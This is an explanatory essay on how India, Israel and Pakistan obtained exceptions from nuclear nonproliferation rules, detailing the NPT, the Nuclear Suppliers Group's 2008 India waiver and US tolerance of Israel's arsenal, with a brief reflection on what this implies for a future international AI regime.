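# Exceptions for Powerful States Outside Nonproliferation Rules, and What They Imply for an AI Regime

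## The nuclear rules and the states that stayed outside them

Most of the world's governments have renounced nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now has about 190 members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Each built nuclear weapons, and each has received some form of special treatment from governments that uphold the treaty and expect other states to keep to it. A holdout is a state that has a regulated capability but remains outside the agreement that regulates it. An exception is special treatment that gives a holdout a benefit, or spares it a penalty, without the obligations that other states accept for the same treatment.

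Critics argue that such exceptions weaken the rule for other states. A government that gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for certain benefits has less reason to be satisfied with that bargain when a neighbour gets the same benefits and keeps its weapons. This argument has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because people who want international control of AI often use the nuclear rules as a model. To judge the argument, readers need to know what each nuclear rule requires, which states it applies to, and which body made it.

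### The bargain and the 1967 date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles and divides states into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them (Article I). Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they keep the promise (Article III). In return, all parties have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how for it (Article IV). Every party, including the nuclear-weapon states, also undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI). The non-nuclear members' promises took effect at once,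 but the disarmament promise has no timeline, as Carl Robichaud, a grant-maker in nuclear security, points out in *Asterisk* magazine.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first exploded a device in 1964. Every other state counts as non-nuclear, even if it has nuclear weapons. India first exploded a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967, by Robichaud's account, and has never announced a test. Building one before the cutoff would not have been enough to qualify Israel, because the definition also requires an explosion.

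So the three could join the treaty today only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would require them to disarm. South Africa dismantled six warheads and then joined. France and China stayed out of the treaty for its first two decades but kept their arsenals when they joined, because they had tested before the treaty's cutoff date.

Moving the date would take an amendment, and Article VIII makes one very hard to pass. A majority of all parties must approve the change, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's 35-member board when the proposal circulates. A majority made up in the same way must then ratify the amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. Any nuclear-weapon state, or any other party on the board at that time, can therefore block the change.

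### What the inspectors may see

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting checks by which the IAEA confirms that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article III requires comprehensive safeguards for every non-nuclear member. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, the agency then has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state. By May 2023 it had concluded comprehensive safeguards agreements with 182 states. The five nuclear-weapon states have lighter arrangements, under which they volunteer certain facilities and the agency selects which of these to inspect.

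India, Israel and Pakistan have "item-specific" safeguards agreements with the IAEA, which cover only the material, facilities and other items that each agreement lists. Israel's and Pakistan's agreements follow the model used before the NPT, while India has its own agreement, under which it designated its civilian facilities for inspection, as Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project, describes. For 2024 the IAEA reported that the safeguarded items in all three countries had remained in peaceful activities. That finding is useful, but it doesn't cover unlisted plants, where a state can still make bomb material.

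The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access. States with comprehensive safeguards must accept all of it if they sign, but the IAEA lets other states choose which measures to accept.

### The suppliers' club

Article III also binds exporters. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under "the safeguards required by this Article". When the buyer is outside the treaty, that phrase could mean inspection of only the goods sold, or of everything nuclear in the buyer's territory. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting NPT members that began to work out the details in 1971, took the narrower reading. Under its understandings, set out in a conference paper from the United Nations (2005), a buyer outside the treaty has to accept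 safeguards on what it imports but not on its other facilities.

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The explosion broke India's commitments to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear supplies only for peaceful purposes, according to the Arms Control Association's 2008 news report *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. The main exporters responded by forming a second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which first met in London in November 1975. The NSG's *Why was the NSG created?* still attributes its founding to an explosion by "a non-nuclear-weapon State", without naming India.

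A new body had a practical advantage over the Zangger Committee because it could include France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT. France's condition was that other suppliers could not outvote it. In a message included in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, Kissinger, then US secretary of state, promised the French foreign minister that the group would act only by consensus. The group has since grown to 48 governments and still adopts its guidelines by consensus, so any member can block a new rule, the repeal of an old one, or the repeal of an exception.

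At first, the need for consensus weakened the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. France opposed making comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply, and the guidelines that the IAEA published for the group in 1978 left that condition out. *India's NSG Membership* (Biswas 2015), an Indian policy paper, notes that the members then did not meet for more than a decade and attributes this to their commercial and political interests. The Gulf War revived the group. Western governments discovered how far Iraq, an NPT member under comprehensive safeguards, had got with a secret weapons programme, and the National Security Archive credits that discovery with producing a consensus for tougher controls.

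Twenty-seven governments adopted the resulting rule in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. The rule, reproduced in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), says that suppliers should not authorise transfers of listed nuclear items to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has an agreement in force for safeguards on all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities ("full-scope" means comprehensive). The rule had two exceptions from the start. Suppliers could still send items essential to the safe operation of an existing facility if that facility was under safeguards, and the rule did not apply to existing agreements and contracts.

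The rule used the NPT's definition of "non-nuclear-weapon state", which covers any state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. It therefore applied to India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which had opened its whole programme to inspection. The Arms Control Association reported that the effect on India was close to a ban on international nuclear trade. Three years later, the treaty's members endorsed the rule at the conference that extended the NPT indefinitely.

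The guidelines are still voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export licences. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), a Washington research institute, Russia exported nuclear equipment to India after the Cold War, and China later exported it to Pakistan, although neither buyer had the comprehensive safeguards that the guidelines required.

### Membership and its benefits

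The NPT has never exempted any state. An exemption frees a state from a rule that would otherwise bind it, and a treaty binds only the states that join. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they have no obligations under the NPT. They also have no rights under it, since Article IV reserves the right to the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology for parties. The treaty does govern how its members deal with states outside it.

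In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group set aside three paragraphs of its guidelines so that its members could trade with India's inspected civilian nuclear facilities. For states without nuclear-weapon status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the group's 1992 rule had reserved such trade for those that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. The group is separate from the treaty, and it could waive this condition because the group itself had set it. The treaty's text did not change, and India did not become a nuclear-weapon state under it.

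That last step depends on the narrow reading of Article III. On that reading, inspection of the exported goods is enough, so exporters who sell to India's safeguarded reactors meet their treaty obligations. If Article III instead requires comprehensive safeguards even for buyers outside the treaty, those exporters are in breach, and the waiver cannot release them. The 1995 endorsement gives the stricter reading some political weight, but it was a conference decision, not an amendment, and the Zangger Committee's understandings had supported the narrow reading for two decades.

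Scholars dispute how much the benefit mattered in getting states to join. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, used declassified records to study Italy, Japan and South Korea, which all ratified the NPT within about two years of India's test. In 1969 President Nixon had ordered American officials not to press other governments to ratify. Five days after the Indian explosion, Kissinger commissioned a review of that policy, and the United States then encouraged Italy and Japan to believe that their continued supply of nuclear fuel and technology depended on ratification. Canada made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea explicitly conditional on joining. O'Mahoney finds this leverage crucial to the decisions, though he does not claim that supply was the only consideration.

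O'Mahoney also discusses studies with different findings. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that, on average, NPT membership either had no effect on whether a state received peaceful nuclear technology or made the state less likely to sign a cooperation agreement with a supplier. Swango searched the diplomatic record of the treaty negotiations and concluded that the negotiators had no shared understanding that states would receive nuclear assistance in exchange for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons.

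These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppliers could threaten to cut off fuel to a few important states even if trade did not generally depend on treaty membership, and before 1992 the NSG had no common rule making it do so. But the disagreement affects how much can be inferred from the Indian case. If exporters never reliably reserved nuclear trade for treaty members, India's waiver took less away from those members than its critics suppose.

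North Korea joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, then announced its withdrawal and tested weapons. Article X permits a party to leave on three months' notice if it states the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United Nations has authorised sanctions against North Korea. Defenders of India, Israel and Pakistan stress that these states never made the promise North Korea made. Biswas, for example, cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran to argue that membership is a poor guide to a state's conduct and that India's record should count for more than whether it signed the treaty. The argument has some force as a point about conduct, but it does not settle what the members who kept their promises are entitled to expect.

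Each of the three holdouts received a different kind of exception. The NSG granted India a public, written waiver in September 2008. Friendly governments tacitly tolerate Israel's undeclared arsenal. They do not ask about it, mention it or penalise Israel for it, and they have published no decision to that effect. Pakistan faced sanctions under American law, but Washington repeatedly set them aside when it wanted Pakistan's help on other matters.

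As of October 2026, no international AI agency with entry conditions exists, so no government has had to decide who may skip them. The idea of an international AI agency dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's founders wrote that superintelligence efforts would probably need something like an IAEA. Robichaud, who discusses their memo in Asterisk, warns that the comparison breaks down quickly, because nuclear inspectors know which activities are dangerous and there is no similar consensus about AI. If governments did reach a consensus and built a regime whose members accept inspection in return for some benefit, such as access to advanced chips, the states with the most capable AI would be well placed to demand the benefit without the inspection. If they got it, the regime could constrain the other members only as long as they still thought the common terms were worth accepting.

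## How India obtained its waiver and what it says

India's waiver took just over three years to negotiate, from July 2005 to September 2008. In that time the US Congress passed a law to make it possible, the Indian government survived a confidence vote by 19 votes, the IAEA's board approved a new kind of inspection agreement, and all 45 governments then in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to set their rule aside for India. The negotiation is the best guide to the waiver's text, because much of the wording is a compromise between conditions India refused to accept and conditions a few small states were reluctant to drop.

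### The 2005 bargain and the American law

On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and Indian Prime Minister Manmohan Singh issued a joint statement. Bush promised to ask Congress to allow full civil nuclear trade with India, and to press for changes in the international rules so that other countries could trade with India too. Singh promised steps to show India's commitment to nonproliferation. According to the preamble to India's later safeguards agreement, which Little India reprinted, the main steps were to separate India's civilian and military nuclear facilities in phases, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA, and voluntarily place them under safeguards.

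President Clinton had treated nuclear trade with India as an eventual goal that would follow major Indian steps on nonproliferation. Bush made it an immediate goal in his second term. *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide* (Levine 2015) gives this account in a review of political scientist Dinshaw Mistry's history of the deal. Levine worked on the legislation as a Senate staff member. A handful of senior American officials negotiated for months without telling the rest of the bureaucracy. Levine concludes from this episode that a country intensely committed to one outcome may have to give way on most of the other points at issue.

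Mistry argues that Singh had no domestic room for further concessions. Singh led a minority government that depended on left-wing parties hostile to the United States, while the main opposition party, the Hindu-nationalist BJP, accused him of endangering the weapons programme. On 29 July 2005 he told parliament that his government would allow no shortage of material for India's "strategic programmes", meaning nuclear weapons. His domestic weakness helped him in the negotiations because, as Levine notes, the speech left it to the Americans to move towards India's position on numerous points.

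In March 2006 Singh announced how India would divide its reactors. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*, India would eventually place 14 thermal power reactors under safeguards. The IAEA already inspected six of these, so the plan added eight. Another eight thermal power reactors would stay outside safeguards, as would two fast breeder reactors, a type that yields more bomb-usable material than it consumes as fuel. India would decide for itself which facilities counted as civilian.

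American law still barred the trade. In December 2006 Congress passed the Henry J. Hyde Act, which let the president waive certain requirements of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 once he had determined in writing that seven things had happened. Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*, lists them:

1. India has given the United States and the IAEA a credible separation plan, and has filed a declaration of its civilian facilities with the IAEA.
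2. India and the IAEA have completed every legal step before signature of an agreement for permanent safeguards on those facilities.
3. The two are making substantial progress towards an Additional Protocol, the IAEA's instrument for wider access, covering India's civil programme.
4. India is working with the United States for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material (the explosive core of a bomb) for weapons.
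5. India is supporting efforts to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that do not yet have full-scale plants.
6. India is enacting and enforcing export controls that match those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar body for missiles.
7. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has decided by consensus to permit supply to India.

None of the seven required India to join the NPT, stop making bomb material or sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a 1996 agreement, still not in force, that would forbid all nuclear explosions. Under the last item, American companies could sell nothing to India until every government in the group had agreed or at least declined to object.

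The two governments finished their bilateral agreement in July 2007. Americans call it the "123 Agreement", after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs such pacts. Under the standard text, a nuclear test by the buyer triggers termination. According to The Wire's *After Fighting US & NSG on Linkage, India Agrees to Tie Japan*, India fought to remove any reference to its test moratorium and got the wording changed. Either side can still end the agreement with a year's notice.

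### The safeguards agreement

Indian and IAEA negotiators completed a draft safeguards agreement in March 2008. The communist parties that kept Singh in office objected to finalising it because they opposed closer relations with Washington, and he failed for months to persuade them. With Bush's term running out, Singh sent the draft to the IAEA anyway. He won the resulting confidence vote on 22 July by 275 to 256, with ten abstentions, after the regional Samajwadi Party changed sides. There were allegations of bribery, and six members came from jail to vote. The IAEA's 35-member board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August.

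The IAEA had typically negotiated a separate agreement for each facility in the three holdout states, but India's is an umbrella agreement to which it can add facilities over time. The board therefore approved the terms before India had formally listed any facility under them, and Pakistan complained about this in a letter to the agency's director general. Ten days after that letter, India circulated a nonbinding list of the facilities it planned to submit by 2014.

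The terms for a listed facility are fairly strict. The Dutch foreign minister summarised them for his parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2008), a letter dated three days after the waiver. India may not use the facility for military purposes or withdraw it from safeguards, and nuclear material under the agreement stays under safeguards wherever India moves it.

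Indian officials described the agreement differently at home. Its preamble mentions India's right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop, and the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, Anil Kakodkar, said that India had accepted permanent safeguards on the basis of permanent supplies. This could suggest that inspections would stop if fuel supplies did. An IAEA source told the Arms Control Association that a preamble creates no rights or obligations. The source said that, under the operative text, safeguards on a facility can end only after India and the agency jointly find that it no longer matters for safeguards, meaning that its nuclear material is gone or unusable. The two sides never published a common position.

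If India were right in this dispute, suppliers that cut off fuel to punish a nuclear test might also lose the inspections they had obtained. India also planned a "strategic reserve" of fuel large enough to run its reactors for their lifetimes if imports stopped. Congress had supported only enough for "reasonable reactor operating requirements", and critics feared that a large stockpile would let India test without serious consequences.

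### What the six states asked for

Ireland's foreign minister told parliament that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had discussed the deal three times between March 2006 and early 2007 (Oireachtas, 2007). India sent a special envoy to Dublin in October 2006 to make its case. On 6 August 2008, the United States gave the group a draft exemption to decide on, which set no conditions on trade. India wanted a "clean" exemption, and its external affairs minister said publicly that it could not accept "prescriptive conditionalities".

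At the meeting in Vienna on 21 and 22 August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland made a joint opening statement. The Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) later published it in full in *NSG statement by the ‘Gang of Six’*. In mild terms, the six recognised India's need for energy, promised not to obstruct civil nuclear cooperation, and said that all their substantive amendments were based on ideas already in UN Security Council resolutions, the domestic laws of member governments or existing supply agreements.

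That last point was shrewd because the domestic laws included those of the United States. The six wanted trade to stop if India tested a weapon, which American law already required of American exporters. They also wanted a ban on transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which American law already restricted tightly. Howard Berman, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had made a similar complaint in an August letter to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2008). He wrote that he found it "incomprehensible" that the administration would seek an exemption with few or none of the Hyde Act's conditions, and that such an exemption would put American firms at a severe competitive disadvantage.

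The six also asked for a periodic review of India's conduct, a binding link to the Additional Protocol and some mention of the test-ban treaty, but they did not ask India to disarm. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, said in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008) that his country would welcome India's accession to the NPT and the test-ban treaty but had left both out of its proposals. Goff counted around 50 proposed amendments, not all of them from the six. Canada and Japan reportedly supported changes too. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that campaigned against the deal, said almost half the group's governments had proposed amendments. The meeting ended without a decision.

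### What each side gave up

The Dutch foreign minister, Maxime Verhagen, then suggested to the Indian government that it could help the group reach a decision by making a political declaration on export controls, peaceful use, testing and the treaty to ban production of bomb material. He passed the same idea to Washington. India would make its own promises, which the group's text could refer to, instead of having to accept conditions in that text.

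India issued the declaration on 5 September, the second day of the next meeting. Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, said that India remained committed to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" and to a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. He promised that India would not be a source of sensitive technologies, including enrichment and reprocessing, and repeated its commitment to sign an Additional Protocol for its civil facilities. He also supported a treaty to ban the production of bomb material, provided it was universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable. Nearly all of this was existing Indian policy, and India's concession was to restate it publicly at that moment, knowing that the group would cite it.

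The Americans agreed to some changes in wording. The final text tied the decision explicitly to Mukherjee's statement, as the Netherlands had requested with Norway's support. It also included firmer references to IAEA safeguards standards and an instruction to the group's chair to consult India and report back. Kimball (2008), the director of the Arms Control Association and one of the deal's most persistent critics, noted that India had resisted any reference to its separation plan, but the final text contains one.

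The six gave up the most. The final text contains no ban on enrichment and reprocessing transfers, no suspension after a test, no periodic review with consequences and no mention of the test-ban treaty, which the Dutch letter attributes to American resistance. Instead of a ban on enrichment and reprocessing transfers, they settled for an expectation that India would not receive them. The group was already negotiating stricter criteria for all such exports, and one draft criterion would have limited them to NPT members. The Arms Control Association reported that the prospect of this criterion helped the United States persuade others not to insist on a separate ban for India. The group did not finish the criteria until 2011.

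### Why small states with a veto gave way

Formally, any one of the 45 governments could have stopped the waiver. In the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate* (2008), Ireland's foreign minister, Micheál Martin, described his country as "one small country among many others", and a member corrected him, saying that Ireland was "coequal with 44 others". Ireland had the same veto as the United States, but using it alone would have harmed Ireland far more.

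*Ireland's 'David' succumbs to nuclear 'Goliaths'*, an Irish newspaper report by Fitzgerald, gives the best account of the last two days, and relies on unnamed Irish officials. By 5 September only Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were still holding out. That day the Irish prime minister, Brian Cowen, received calls from Bush and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, and a letter in which the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, pointed out that 25 of the 27 European Union members supported the deal. Austrian diplomats told the Irish that "three of us is too few, we're too exposed politically". New Zealand sent similar signals. One source said Ireland "never considered going it alone".

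Resistance collapsed because each government that gave in left the remaining holdouts facing more blame and pressure. A bloc of ten might have held out. Martin explained why Ireland couldn't form one with its usual partners in the New Agenda Coalition, a group of seven states that press for disarmament. Of the seven, only Ireland and New Zealand worked to improve the deal. Brazil and South Africa strongly supported it because of their wider relations with India. Sweden and Mexico were broadly neutral, and Egypt did not belong to the suppliers' group. The European Union couldn't take a common position either, because France and Britain had backed the deal from the start.

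Accounts of the pressure differ. An Irish source said Bush was very friendly on the telephone and made no threats, while WILPF quoted a claim of "nasty threats" and intimidation. A diplomat at the meeting told Reuters that many members had felt some American pressure to decide, and that they received the final decision in silence. Even without an explicit threat, a government would understand three such messages in a day as pressure, and the Irish officials also had Indian investment in mind. They had little support at home for resisting. Fitzgerald found that only one Irish politician, Michael D. Higgins, had raised the issue publicly.

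There was also a respectable case for agreeing. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, supported the deal. Martin quoted ElBaradei's predecessor, Hans Blix, who had said in 2006 that the suppliers adopted their rule to induce India, Israel and Pakistan to give up nuclear weapons. Blix argued that since none of them was going to, the inducement had become a punishment, and the world might gain something by dropping it. Martin saw the gain as eight more reactors under inspection. Higgins replied that eight others would stay beyond anyone's control, and that the government was settling for something "better than nothing".

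### The votes in Congress

The Hyde Act required Congress to wait 30 days before voting on the bilateral agreement, but too little of the session remained for that. Bush submitted the agreement on 10 September and asked Congress to act quickly. He certified that India had filed its declaration of civilian facilities, although an IAEA spokeswoman said eight days later that it had "not yet" done so. Congress dealt with the missing declaration by requiring that India's eventual list not be "materially inconsistent" with the separation plan it had presented to its parliament in 2006.

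Berman, who had attacked the administration's approach in August, agreed to let the House vote quickly. In return, Rice promised that the administration would make it its "highest priority" to get the suppliers' group to ban enrichment and reprocessing exports to states outside the NPT. The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate by 86 to 13 on 1 October. Before its vote, the Senate rejected an amendment declaring it American policy to end nuclear trade if India conducted a nuclear test. The bill's managers called it unnecessary because existing law and the administration's statements already settled the point.

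### What the waiver says

The Nuclear Suppliers Group deliberates in private, but it had its decision published. The IAEA circulated the text to its members under the cover *Communication dated 10 September 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of Germany* (2008). The group's text, *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), has five numbered paragraphs and fits on two pages.

Paragraph 1 states general aims, such as averting the further spread of nuclear weapons, and ends by noting "the energy needs of India".

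Paragraph 2 lists what India had done or promised. The governments "have taken note of steps that India has voluntarily taken". The steps are:

- to separate its civilian facilities and declare them to the IAEA;
- to conclude the safeguards agreement;
- to sign and adhere to an Additional Protocol for its civil facilities;
- to refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states without it;
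- to set up effective national export controls;
- to match its export lists to the group's and follow the group's guidelines;
- to continue its unilateral test moratorium and work towards a treaty banning the production of bomb material.

This paragraph deliberately uses weak verbs. Taking note of a voluntary step records it without making it binding.

Paragraph 3 contains the decision. It begins "Based on the commitments and actions mentioned above, as reiterated by India" on 5 September. This is the link the Dutch asked for. The next words, "and without prejudice to national positions thereon", let each government keep its own view of what those commitments amount to.

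Clause 3(a) then lifts the comprehensive safeguards condition for India. Members "may transfer trigger list items and/or related technology to India" for peaceful purposes in facilities under IAEA safeguards, despite paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the guidelines. The trigger list covers nuclear materials, reactors and specialised equipment. In the guidelines then in force, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007), paragraph 4(a) is the 1992 rule on comprehensive safeguards, and 4(b) and 4(c) contain its two original exceptions.

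Everything else in the guidelines still applies to India. A buyer must formally assure the supplier that it will not use the goods in any nuclear explosive device. Suppliers may attach extra conditions under paragraph 4(e), and in 2008 the national policies of Australia and Japan still required comprehensive safeguards. Under the waiver, sensitive exports also "remain subject to paragraphs 6 and 7", which discourage such exports but do not ban them. Under them, suppliers should "exercise restraint", encourage buyers to accept multinational plants instead of national ones, and require consent before a transferred enrichment plant produces uranium enriched above 20 per cent. Ireland tried to strengthen this discouragement by stating its understanding that no member currently intended to transfer such technology to India.

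Clause 3(b) grants the same permission for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Clause 3(c) requires members to tell each other at every annual meeting about approved transfers to India, and invites them to share their bilateral agreements. Under clause 3(d), the chair consults India and reports back.

Clause 3(e) is the closest thing in the text to an enforcement provision. If one or more governments consider that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", the members "will meet, and then act in accordance with paragraph 16 of the Guidelines". Paragraph 16 mentions testing, though the clause itself doesn't.

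Paragraph 4 asks the chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, so that India can follow them. According to Kimball, India had wanted a part in deciding those changes but received only consultation. Paragraph 5 deals with publication.

### Who could take the waiver back

If India tests a nuclear weapon, a single concerned government can bring about a meeting under clause 3(e). Under paragraph 16 of the guidelines, suppliers should consult promptly if they believe a buyer has violated an understanding, "particularly in the case of an explosion of a nuclear device". While they consult, each should consider suspending its exports. Afterwards they "should agree on an appropriate response", which could include ending nuclear transfers to that buyer.

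Members can "agree" to a collective cut-off only by consensus, so one member that wants to go on selling can prevent it. Before 6 September 2008, Ireland could have used the same rule to preserve the ban by objecting, whereas a supplier with contracts in India can now use it to preserve the permission to trade. Russia had already negotiated the sale of four more reactors by August 2008, and France had a preliminary agreement. The six states gave up their greatest leverage when they joined the consensus and could not regain it.

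Several governments tried to close this gap by declaring how they read the text. The Arms Control Association reported that New Zealand said on the day of the decision that it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested. If that is right, a test would end the exemption automatically and the 1992 rule would apply again. The Netherlands similarly declared the decision valid for as long as India kept its voluntary commitments. Japan told the meeting that "the logical consequence is to terminate trade". Ireland expected India to honour all its commitments and said that any breach would require the group to review its decision, which is a weaker claim than New Zealand's.

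These readings have some support in the text, but the case against automatic lapse is stronger. The operative paragraph does open with the words "based on", and the moratorium is among the commitments on which the decision rests. However, the six had proposed an explicit suspension clause and failed to get it, and it is hard to read into two general words a condition that the negotiators refused to write down. The text also does not name anyone who would declare that the exemption had lapsed. The national statements came after the group's decision and are not part of it. The governments that made them sometimes said less in public than they had in Vienna. Japan's prime minister, Yasuo Fukuda, told reporters two days later that the group would "hold discussions" if it detected a violation (Domen and Kanazaki, 2008, *Prime Minister defends approval of U.S.-India nuclear pact*).

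The statements do show how the governments that made them would probably behave. The waiver permits exports but does not require them, so any government can stop its own without asking the others. According to Auner and Salisbury, Japan's foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, later said at a press conference in New Delhi that Japan would have no option but to suspend cooperation if India conducted a nuclear test. The Wire reported that India afterwards accepted a link to its test moratorium in its agreement with Japan, having refused the United States such a link.

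American law is firmer on nuclear testing than the waiver is. Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to end nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that tests, and the law treats India as such a state for this purpose. The president can waive the cut-off, but Squassoni explains that this would take at least 60 days to take effect and that Congress could vote against it. The administration also told Congress in January 2008 that its fuel assurances were not "meant to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". Berman released that answer on 2 September, two days before the final meeting, and Singh's opponents accused him of misleading the country.

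A cut-off under American law would not stop other countries' exports. Berman and Squassoni both objected on commercial grounds that, after a test, American firms would have to stop while competitors could continue. Kimball called the waiver a "nonproliferation disaster", but he predicted that after a test the group would meet at once and that suppliers would very likely end their trade. He may be right about most of them, but his prediction depends on political expectations, and one major supplier that kept selling fuel could replace much of what the others withheld.

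### What India accepted, beside what ordinary members accept

The table compares India's 2008 commitments with those of an ordinary non-nuclear member of the NPT. The entries for ordinary members come from the treaty, including its rule on exports, which *Export Controls* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reproduces. India's entries come from the waiver, the separation plan and Mukherjee's statement.

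| Subject | Ordinary non-nuclear NPT member | India in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Binding promise never to make or acquire them | Keeps its arsenal and may enlarge it; states a policy of no first use |
| Safeguards | Comprehensive: all nuclear material in the state | Facility-specific: 14 of 22 thermal power reactors by 2014, and future reactors that India calls civilian; promises an Additional Protocol for civil facilities only |
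| Testing | Ruled out, because the member may not make an explosive device at all | Voluntary, unilateral moratorium |
| Export controls | Binding duty to supply listed nuclear items to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | National control law; promises to follow the suppliers' guidelines and to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states without it |
| Disarmament duty | Binding duty to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith | No binding duty; political support for a global ban on nuclear weapons |

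The commitments also differ in legal force. India's safeguards agreement is legally binding, and according to the IAEA, India cannot end it alone. Most of the other commitments are policy statements that India could change without breaking any treaty. An ordinary NPT member must give notice before leaving the treaty, but India does not have to give anyone notice before a nuclear test.

Export controls are the only area where India promised more than most NPT members do. The treaty lets its members sell enrichment and reprocessing plants if the buyer accepts safeguards. In 2008, only 45 governments had adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's stricter guidelines, and India agreed to follow them without being a member. Goff, announcing the decision for New Zealand in Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008), acknowledged that India had not been involved in spreading weapons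 technology or materials to other countries since its own tests.

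## Israel and tolerance without a written decision

Unlike India's waiver, Israel's exception has no published text. It consists of what other governments, chiefly the United States, refrain from asking, saying or doing about Israel's nuclear weapons. Historians trace this tolerance to 26 September 1969, when President Richard Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, talked alone in the Oval Office. No record of the conversation has turned up in either country's archives, so any account of what they agreed rests on documents from before and after it.

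### How Washington stopped asking

Cohen and Burr recount in *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006) that Israel secretly began building its nuclear site at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. American officials did not work out its purpose until December 1960. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson then arranged yearly visits by American inspectors, but the Israelis hid their work well, and by late 1966 they had reached the threshold of a bomb.

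Israel had pledged not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and much of the later argument was about what "introduce" meant. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, was negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador. Warnke held that a state introduced nuclear weapons once it possessed all the physical parts of one, while Rabin held that it did so only by testing a weapon or publicly acknowledging it. Warnke tried and failed to make the sale conditional on Israel signing the NPT, and each government kept its own definition in the letters that completed the sale. Warnke later told Cohen that Rabin's answer had made him realise that Israel already had the bomb.

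Nixon took office two months later. Senior officials at the Pentagon and the State Department wanted Israel to sign the NPT and stop its weapons work, but they disagreed about how hard to push. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, called for pressure and wrote in a memorandum that without it the United States would be in "a conspiracy with Israel" (Burr and Cohen, 2014, *Electronic Briefing Book No. 485*).

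Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, set out the case for secrecy in a July 1969 draft, *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (Kissinger 1969). He reasoned that the United States could not control the Israeli programme and might not want to try. Israel might already have weapons, but Washington could perhaps persuade the Israelis to keep them secret, because the international consequences were "not triggered until it becomes public knowledge". One consequence he feared was a Soviet nuclear guarantee to the Arab states.

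Kissinger also listed the objections to ignoring Israel's nuclear program and delivering the jets. Doing so would make the United States complicit and leave it with "an indefensible record", since it professed to want to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel could also reveal its nuclear capability "indirectly but unmistakably" without breaking any promise. Burr and Cohen found nothing in the file to show whether Nixon ever received this draft.

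Secrecy also made it hard to punish Israel. In a passage quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Nixon was concerned over Israeli nukes*, Kissinger wrote that if Washington withheld the jets, it would come under enormous domestic pressure to explain why. An honest explanation would have made the Israeli bomb public.

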